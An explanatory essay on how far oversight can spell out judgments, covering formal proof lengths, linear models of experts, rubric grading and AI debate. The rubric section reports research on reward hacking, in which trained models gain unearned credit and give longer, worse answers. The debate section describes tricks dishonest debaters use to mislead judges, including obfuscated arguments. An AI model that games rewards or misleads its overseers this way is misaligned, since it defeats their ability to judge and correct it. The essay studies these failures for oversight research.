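In one of Zhu's anecdotes, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street of n houses, numbered from 1, where the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The task was to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for every possible length of street. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told the same story in a podcast interview as a reason to doubt factored cognition, since an answer found this way doesn't sound very decomposable.

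This answer does have a short explicit reconstruction, though:

1. The two sides are equal exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
3. This is Pell's equation. By a classical theorem, its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting it off at every second stage gives 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on, where the top number is 2n + 1 and the bottom number is 2x.
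4. Only 577/408 gives a street of the right length, with n = 288 and x = 204. The numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

An experienced number theorist could see the first two steps within a minute and would know the third by heart. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing just "came to" him. Berndt may be right, but the puzzle is an easy case because the theory it needs already existed. Nobody has shown that small explicit steps would have led to the results that opened new areas of mathematics.

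### Steps a mind can't unpack

Rafael Harth argues in *Intuition* that flashes of insight are ordinary thinking. People are unaware of most of the steps their brains take, as when they catch a ball, and only call it intuition when they can't explain an impressive result. Someone may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. They will then cite the proof, even though it can't be why they first believed the conjecture.

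Harth uses the term *primitives* for the steps that a mind can carry out but not inspect. Factored cognition can divide a task only until it reaches the primitives of the people doing it. Ramanujan had some very powerful primitives, which people seem to acquire through talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours. A worker who sees one small task for 15 minutes won't acquire many. Experts start with a better set, but in Harth's view the tree can't extend it much.

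Christiano had assumed that HCH needs only a modest multiple of a computation's budget to know everything the computation knows. A commenter on Zhu's post thinks that reverse engineering an AI system that reasons like Ramanujan could easily require a budget that grows faster than linearly with the system's own, or even faster than any polynomial, because the overseer might first have to develop new theory to explain why the system's methods work. This is a guess, and nobody has measured the growth. Another suggestion in the discussion is that the overseer could reject any computation it can't understand within a fixed budget. That would limit the work, but the overseer might then have to reject a system that reasons like Ramanujan.

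### The length of a fully explicit proof

If the overseer only wants to know whether a theorem is true, the cost is much better understood. In a *formal proof*, every step follows from axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A new proof can cite any of these theorems and definitions.

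The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed one of the first formal proof languages in the late 1960s, found that a formal version might be 10 or 20 times as long, and that the factor stayed about the same throughout a textbook. In 2000, Freek Wiedijk compared several formal texts with their originals, compressing the files so that long variable names and spacing would count for less, and got a factor of about four. If the factor stays constant, spelling out every step multiplies the length of a proof but doesn't make it grow exponentially.

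Three large projects give some idea of the lengths involved:

| Theorem | Ordinary proof | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (the densest packing of spheres) | About 250 pages, plus 3 gigabytes of programs and data | 500,000 lines, about 20 work-years by people |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 17 pages | 500,000 lines by AI, later cut to 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines by AI, in 11 days |

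The Fermat proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* has about 100,000 lines for each page of Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper. But Wiles could cite earlier work, and most of that work was missing from Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, describes the literature that the AI agents formalized as thousands of pages. If that means 5,000 pages of 45 lines, the de Bruijn factor is about 47, excluding 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. About 7% of the remaining lines come from failed attempts. Shortening the proof by as much as people shortened the one for 24 dimensions would reduce the factor to about 19. This rough calculation suggests that one of the hardest proofs in mathematics has an ordinary de Bruijn factor.

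Writing formal proofs used to be the main obstacle, but in 2026 it became fast. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could repeat its 11-day Fermat run from August in 30 hours. The August run produced about six billion output tokens, which The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices at $300,000 using the public rate for a comparable model.

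### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, though it looks right at first glance. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

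An expert can spot this at once because the statement is short. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, is much harder to state. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized the whole proof and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

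People also have to check that a formal proof covers the result it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

Someone then has to run the check, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts Lean-checked results but calls this basically an appeal to authority. That seems fair, though the authority is a program that other people can inspect and run again, and Anthropic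 used two independent checkers on the Fermat proof.

### How lemmas hold back the exponential

Formal proofs stay this short because they can prove a lemma once and cite it many times. Suppose an endless row of dominoes is numbered from 0. Domino 0 falls, and whenever a domino falls, the next one falls. We want to prove that domino 2^30 falls, without using mathematical induction. Proving this one domino at a time takes 2^30 steps, or about 1.07 billion.

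A better way is to prove lemmas about longer jumps. Applying the original rule twice shows that, for every x, if domino x falls, so does domino x + 2. Applying this lemma twice gives a jump of 4, and applying that one twice gives a jump of 8. After 30 such lemmas, each proved in two steps, the jump is 2^30. One more step applies the last lemma to domino 0, which makes 61 steps in all.

The lemmas save work because each one covers every domino, so someone has to think of the general statement first. Memoization alone wouldn't have helped, because the slow proof never repeats a subproblem.

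Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in standard first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts, a process called *cut elimination*. In the domino proof, this replaces the 30th lemma with two copies of the 29th, then four copies of the 28th, and so on, until the proof has a billion steps again.

The gap can be much larger. Call a number n "good" if, whenever any domino x falls, domino x + 2^n falls too. The original rule makes 0 good, and making the same jump twice shows that if n is good, so is n + 1. Good numbers therefore follow the same rules as falling dominoes, and the same 61 steps prove that 2^30 is good. So domino 2^(2^30) falls, and that number has about 323 million digits. Each repetition of the trick adds another exponential for only a little more work. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently proved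 that some theorems have short proofs with lemmas, while their shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower 2^2^2^… that gets taller as the theorems get longer, so no fixed number of exponentials can bound the growth.

The Fermat formalization relied heavily on lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas within individual files. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every statement in a shared graph with a plain-language description, so that agents can find and reuse it. Reuse may be only part of the reason, because the platform also sped up compilation and helped the agents keep to a plan.

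### A proof of 200 terabytes

For some theorems, every known proof is enormous, even with lemmas. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². They found that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

A list of 7,824 colours certifies the first half of this result. There are fewer than 10,000 triples, so a person could check them all in a few days. Proving the second half requires ruling out about 3.6 × 10^2355 colourings. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts and ran a SAT solver on them, which took 800 processor cores about two days. A computer has checked the resulting proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000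 years to read it.

The proof contains a huge number of lemmas in the form of learned clauses, but these are about the colours of particular numbers. A more general lemma might make the proof short, as in the domino example, but nobody knows whether one exists. For now, an overseer can be confident that 7,825 is the limit without knowing why.

### Choosing the route

Lean can't check whether a lemma is worth proving or how long the proof will take, and Anthropic's agents often had to judge both. On the fifth morning of the Fermat run, the agents' shared plan included an estimate of one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for one major theorem. They finished it that evening. Another agent had estimated that a different lemma would take a few days, but a colleague noticed that its proof needed a result that was expected to take months. The agents used these judgments to decide where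 to spend their effort, but the validity of the finished proof doesn't depend on whether the judgments were good.

AI systems can now find new proofs as well as check them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. So some mathematical insight can be reproduced cheaply, but OpenAI did this by training another network, which leaves the insight as unexplained as before. For the October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, of which the model had fully solved 63%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that only ten of the proofs come with a summary of what the model tried. Even such a summary may leave out the real reasons for the model's choices, as Harth's two-minute proof did.

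A proof can also be correct without helping its readers find the next one. Henry Yuen, an expert on one of the problems OpenAI solved, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's paper explains routine preparations at length but introduces the crucial idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. He adds that the Lean proof provides no understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers, but only once they understand them. An overseer can know whether a theorem is true without this understanding, but needs it to decide which line of research to fund.

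### Fields without formal definitions

Conclusions are harder to reuse safely outside mathematics. Lean rejects a proof that cites a lemma without meeting its conditions. A medical trial might find that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 60, and a later argument about 80-year-olds might cite it as "the drug lowers blood pressure". Someone has to notice the difference, and may have to go back to the trial to see whether it matters. If that happens at every citation, reusing conclusions saves much less work.

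Errors also build up in informal arguments. An argument that depends on 30 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only about a 21% chance that all of them are right. A formal proof can cite 30,000 theorems without this problem. Informal arguments can compensate by supporting a conclusion in several independent ways, but these aren't independent if they all rely on the same doubtful claim.

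Some claims about software can be proved formally. Programmers can define what it means for a program to stay within its own memory, then prove that it does, with the advantages of named and reused lemmas. "This program is safe to release" has no such formal definition. Even the Hodge conjecture, a precise mathematical statement, currently takes over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib just to state. If someone did write a formal definition of "safe to release", people would have to judge whether it was the right one, because Lean can't check that.

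## Expert ratings and rubrics: how much of a holistic judgment a short list captures

When nobody can define a judgment formally, people usually ask an expert. Experts often say that their judgments depend on the whole pattern of evidence, because the meaning of one cue can depend on the others. If so, spelling out a judgment could take a very long list, since even 11 yes/no cues can form 2,048 patterns. An additive rule gives each cue a fixed number of points and adds them to a constant, so it needs only 12 numbers for 11 cues. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how much of an expert's judgment such a rule captures.

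### Fitting a model to a judge

Researchers take a judge's verdicts on many past cases and write the cues in each case as numbers. They then use linear regression to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the verdicts. This weighted sum is called a *linear model of the judge*. Researchers fit it only to the judge's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were right.

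Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied this to a task that the psychologist Paul Meehl had picked because clinicians thought it depended heavily on patterns. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could compare the ratings by the psychologists and by the models of them with the diagnoses.

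On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of the psychologist it modeled (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), so its 12 numbers accounted for about 59% of the variation in those ratings. Some of the rest may come from patterns, but much of it is probably inconsistency, since people who see the same case twice often rate it differently. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels much of this inconsistency, and a linear model of the average rating reached a correlation of 0.89.

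The models were also slightly more accurate than the psychologists. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

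An equation that Goldberg used shows where the gain comes from:

accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear rule predicts the diagnoses (0.46), Rₛ is how well a linear model predicts the psychologist (0.77), and G is how closely the rule and the model agree (0.68). C is how closely the psychologist's departures from the linear model match the diagnoses' departures from the best linear rule (0.08). The first term comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model makes Rₛ equal to 1, which raises the first term to 0.31, and removes the second. So the psychologists had a little valid knowledge that the model didn't capture, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this knowledge raised it. The averaged ratings, which were already fairly consistent, were instead more accurate than their model (0.35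 compared with 0.33).

Later research found much the same on other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 data, the average correlation between judges and their linear models was 0.80. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models would have reached about 0.64.

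Experts seemed to have more knowledge that the linear models missed. C, which measures this knowledge, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts may use patterns among the cues, or they may notice cues the researchers left out. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, so comparisons between groups of studies may be misleading.

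### Why adding works so well

The exact weights turn out to matter surprisingly little. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared judges and their models with two much cruder rules. One used random weights and the other gave every cue the same weight, after putting all the cues on a common scale. The researchers supplied only the direction of each cue, such as whether a higher test score should count for or against a student. These are the correlations with the true outcomes:

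| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
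| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column overstates how well the fitted weights predict, because the researchers chose those weights using the same outcomes they then predicted. On new students, the fitted weights reached only 0.57 for grades, which is worse than equal weights.

Equal weights do well partly because different weightings of the same cues give similar totals. If two cues X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. Dawes adds that the effect seems to hold as long as the cues aren't negatively related.

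A plain sum of cues could closely fit the judgments of someone who relies on interactions in every case, as the ellipses illustrate. Their values came from the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for size, shape and shade. Every term multiplies two cues, so the effect of each cue depends on the others, yet a sum of the three predicted the values almost perfectly. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a value of 12 and a sum of 6, scores of 4, 1 and 1 give a value of 9 and a sum of 6, and scores of 5, 5 and 5 give a value of 75 and a sum of 15. The sum can't separate the first two ellipses, but their values are similar, and it puts the third far ahead.

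An additive rule works here because raising any of the three scores always raises the value. It fails badly when a cue's effect reverses depending on the others. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two cues is present (the parity function). If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the cues correlates with the answer. The high correlations suggest that experts' verdicts mostly don't depend on cues in this way, at least in the cases researchers collected. They don't show how the experts reached those verdicts, so an overseer can use the sum to predict a verdict but can't treat the weights as the expert's reasons.

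### Broken legs and the reading of cues

Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began much of this research, described a case that any formula would get wrong. An equation predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will ignore the equation.

Such cases hardly affect a formula's average accuracy. If one occurs on one night in a thousand, overlooking it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an overseer may care about that night more than all the others, and the formula can get it wrong even when the overall correlation is high. Each exception takes only a line to write down, so the number of lines doesn't grow exponentially, but nobody can list every possible exception in advance.

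Experts could correct the formula's mistakes by overruling it, but they may do so too often. In several of the studies Meehl reviewed, clinicians had information that the formula lacked, and the formula still did at least as well. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using one of Goldberg's formulas for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors. As far as Dawes and Goldberg knew, nobody had found a clinician more accurate than the formula.

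A more serious objection is that someone has to choose the cues and read them. The MMPI had already turned each patient into 11 numbers, but a tissue sample or a legal brief doesn't come with any. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored a number of features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the feature scores did predict survival. The regression spells out only the final step of combining the scores. Recognising a feature under the microscope remains a learned evaluation.

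Karelaia and Hogarth's data also suggest that finding the cues is an important part of expert skill. On tasks with more than three cues, judges' average accuracy was 0.62 when they had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The two averages come from different tasks, though, so something else may explain the gap.

Separating the final step can still be useful. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups opposed it, with ballistics experts on both sides arguing about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and they said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on these three points, without having to spell out how they reached their scores, and the researchers weighted the scores equally.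 They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city adopted it.

### Grading AI answers with a rubric

Developers now grade open-ended AI answers in a similar way. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. Experts write the criteria for each question, or a language model generates them, often from a good reference answer. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points divided by the largest possible total. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that this scoring method assumes the criteria contribute independently and linearly. A rubric is therefore an additive rule with weights chosen in advance rather than fitted to an expert's past verdicts.

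Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby gives 10 points for explaining when to seek emergency care, 4 for asking the baby's age, and 3 each for advice on fluids and on taking the baby's temperature. An answer that explains only when to seek emergency care scores 50%, and so does an answer that covers everything except that.

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is a large test of this kind. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to assess Google's AI-written search summaries and found a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

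The same study rechecked how well the AI grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians. On 3,000 examples, the agreement was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. (The measure, macro-F1, has a maximum of 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, even if one is much more common.) So the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) couldn't separate differences of opinion from inconsistency, because no physician rated the same case twice.

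Even a single criterion may take skill to interpret. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares people and language models that graded with the same rubric. It attributes the difference between them mainly to clinical knowledge of the local context, which the rubric didn't contain.

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a verdict into criteria makes grading more reliable. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a system of yes/no criteria for health advice had an agreement of 0.876 with six experts, against 0.291 for a method that scored answers against general principles. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent advantage from dividing an overall rubric into parts, and reported that the way graders combine the parts affects the result.

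### Lawyers with and without the list

Agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the total matches an expert's overall verdict. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. A language model wrote answers to each task under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written. For others, they chose the better answer in each pair.

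The lawyers' choices put the three levels in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. These averages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because with only three levels per task, a single swap lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. In individual comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, while the rubric gave it a higher score 54.2% of the time. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring. In about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, the better and worse answers received the same points.

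Length may explain much of the gap, because the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to every comparison, removing it would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's result. But a good legal answer may need to be longer to cover exceptions, so some of the advantage associated with length could reflect real quality.

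*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, adds that the instructions raised or lowered every aspect of quality at once. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect this. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. The review also notes that a preference includes neither reasons nor a grade that still holds when the other answers change. So these rubrics fairly clearly missed things that lawyers could see, but it's less clear how much of what they missed was legal skill.

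### Training against the list

When developers use a rubric as a reward in training, they push the model toward answers that score high, whereas nobody had designed the patients, students or legal answers in the studies above to do so. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores them with the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this in fields such as medicine, where no program can check the answer. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on rubrics worked better than training on a judge's overall ratings.

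Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model this way and then checked its answers with a panel of three much stronger models. With a weak judge, the model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. Often the judge gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

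The answers got worse even with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it graded without it. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to mistakes or things it should leave out. That imbalance is hard to avoid, because an answer can go wrong in many more ways than anyone can list. These results come from a panel of AI models and only one training run per setup, but all three panel members agreed on the direction.

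*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a further cause, which is that summing scores lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

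They then trained models with different ways of combining the criteria. In the table, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual case, and "appropriateness" is the score on separate physician-written criteria that the training never used:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
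| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long answer. Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. A group is a simple interaction in which each criterion counts only if the others are met. Specifying a group takes a few extra words rather than an entry for every pattern, so these rubrics could include some of the missing structure without growing exponentially.

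Grouping doesn't solve the problem, since a model can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another. Appropriateness stayed well below where it started, and an AI judge, not clinicians, measured it. The effect also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, which the researchers can't fully explain.

These failures are consistent with the studies of clinicians and students. In ordinary answers, good features tend to occur together, so an easy criterion is useful evidence about a difficult one. For example, someone who knows when a baby needs a hospital usually also knows how to take its temperature. Training weakens that link by producing the easy features without the difficult ones. Dawes's condition that the cues must not be negatively related may then no longer hold. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8,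 then X + 2Y and 2X + Y are uncorrelated, so it matters a great deal which rule the rubric uses.

Researchers are trying several other remedies, though none makes the list of criteria complete. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

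The physician-written criteria that showed the drop in appropriateness were also a short list. They remained informative because training never rewarded the model for meeting them. An overseer can keep such a list out of training, but it will probably become less reliable if developers repeatedly use its results to select a version of the model.

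## Physics questions argued step by step: when an opponent chooses the steps

A model trained against a rubric adapts its answers to a list that someone else wrote, whereas AI systems in a debate choose for themselves how to split the question into claims for the judge. When people tried debate on physics problems, dishonest debaters could choose their claims so that neither side could find the mistake. This weakens the earlier hope that debate could get around the exponential cost of spelling out a judgment.

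### One path through an exponentially large argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every destination or every fact about Bali, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest point against the other's answer.

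Extra turns let the judge settle harder questions. If one debater may present a certificate, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in NP. If a second debater may reply, the judge can also settle questions of the form "Is there a plan to which nobody has a good objection?" If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. That class includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length and the result of a simulation with exponentially many steps. The halving method from the prime-counting debate narrows a simulation of a billion steps to a single step in 30 rounds, and the judge can check that step.

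This seemed to keep the judge's work from growing exponentially. If an argument splits every claim into ten and goes ten levels deep, it ends in ten billion claims, but a judge who follows one path reads only a hundred. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes an extension to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose certificates are exponentially long. So any answer seemed within reach if a person could follow each step of an argument for it, however long the argument was.

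These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered them as an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to handle all of PSPACE. They hoped trained networks would learn enough to pick the right branch of an argument without exploring the others, much as a chess network picks a good move without search.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems such as ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges were hired online and were often careless. Later judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they were attentive but still found the debate questions hard.

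Dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers added rules to stop them:

- Some debaters evaded questions. Under the new rules, each debater states claims and objects to the other's, and the debate continues on one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.
- Some made only true claims that together gave a false impression. The opponent can now choose to debate whether the claims support the answer.
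- Some used vague words and settled on a meaning later. The opponent can now question a copy of the debater from the moment of the original statement. People can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

The rules also had to deal with probabilities. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore chose a logarithmic scoring rule. Under it, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, and so loses points on average.

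### How small doubts add up

Even with these rules, honest arguments became long. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees with around 30 claims each, although the debaters had expanded less than half of either tree. By the time the debaters reached claims that a judge could assess, they hardly disagreed, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers think is probably unreasonable.

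The gaps are so small because a long argument divides one large disagreement among many steps. A debater can therefore reject the conclusion while almost agreeing with every step. The following figures assume independent errors and an argument that needs all its steps:

| Steps | Chance that all are right, at 99% each | At 99.9% each | Reliability each step needs for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
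| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.65% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.89% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 99.96% |

A computer that checks formal proofs easily meets the standard in the last column, but a layperson assessing claims about the forces on an iceberg almost certainly doesn't.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

An *obfuscated argument* makes this much worse. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but the error lies in a few of its very many steps, and neither knows which. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare such an argument to one giant function that contains all the code for a task. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are.

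Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as a simple example. Mathematicians know that this number isn't prime, although nobody has found its factors. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater gives the result of a standard test, with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
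2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because someone who could always tell whether there was a factor below X could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Checking a few steps hardly helps a judge tell whether an argument is honest. Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest one would have one false step in a thousand. If the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is honest rises from 50% to only 50.5%.

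The researchers don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that the proof is easy to check and that factoring is hard. If the honest proof contained an error, the opponent should have been able to find it, whereas nobody could be expected to find the false claim about X. The judge therefore needs to know whether a debater would have found a mistake if there had been one. In the physics debates, there seemed to be no reliable way to tell.

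Obfuscated arguments are also easy to make. In a version of the researchers' example from formal logic, a debater wants to prove a false claim, F, using a coin flip nobody saw. The debater asserts that the coin landed heads, and that if it did, F is true. If the coin landed heads, the second statement is false. If it landed tails, the first is false and the second counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one of the two statements is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each of them in the same way with another unseen coin, which gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

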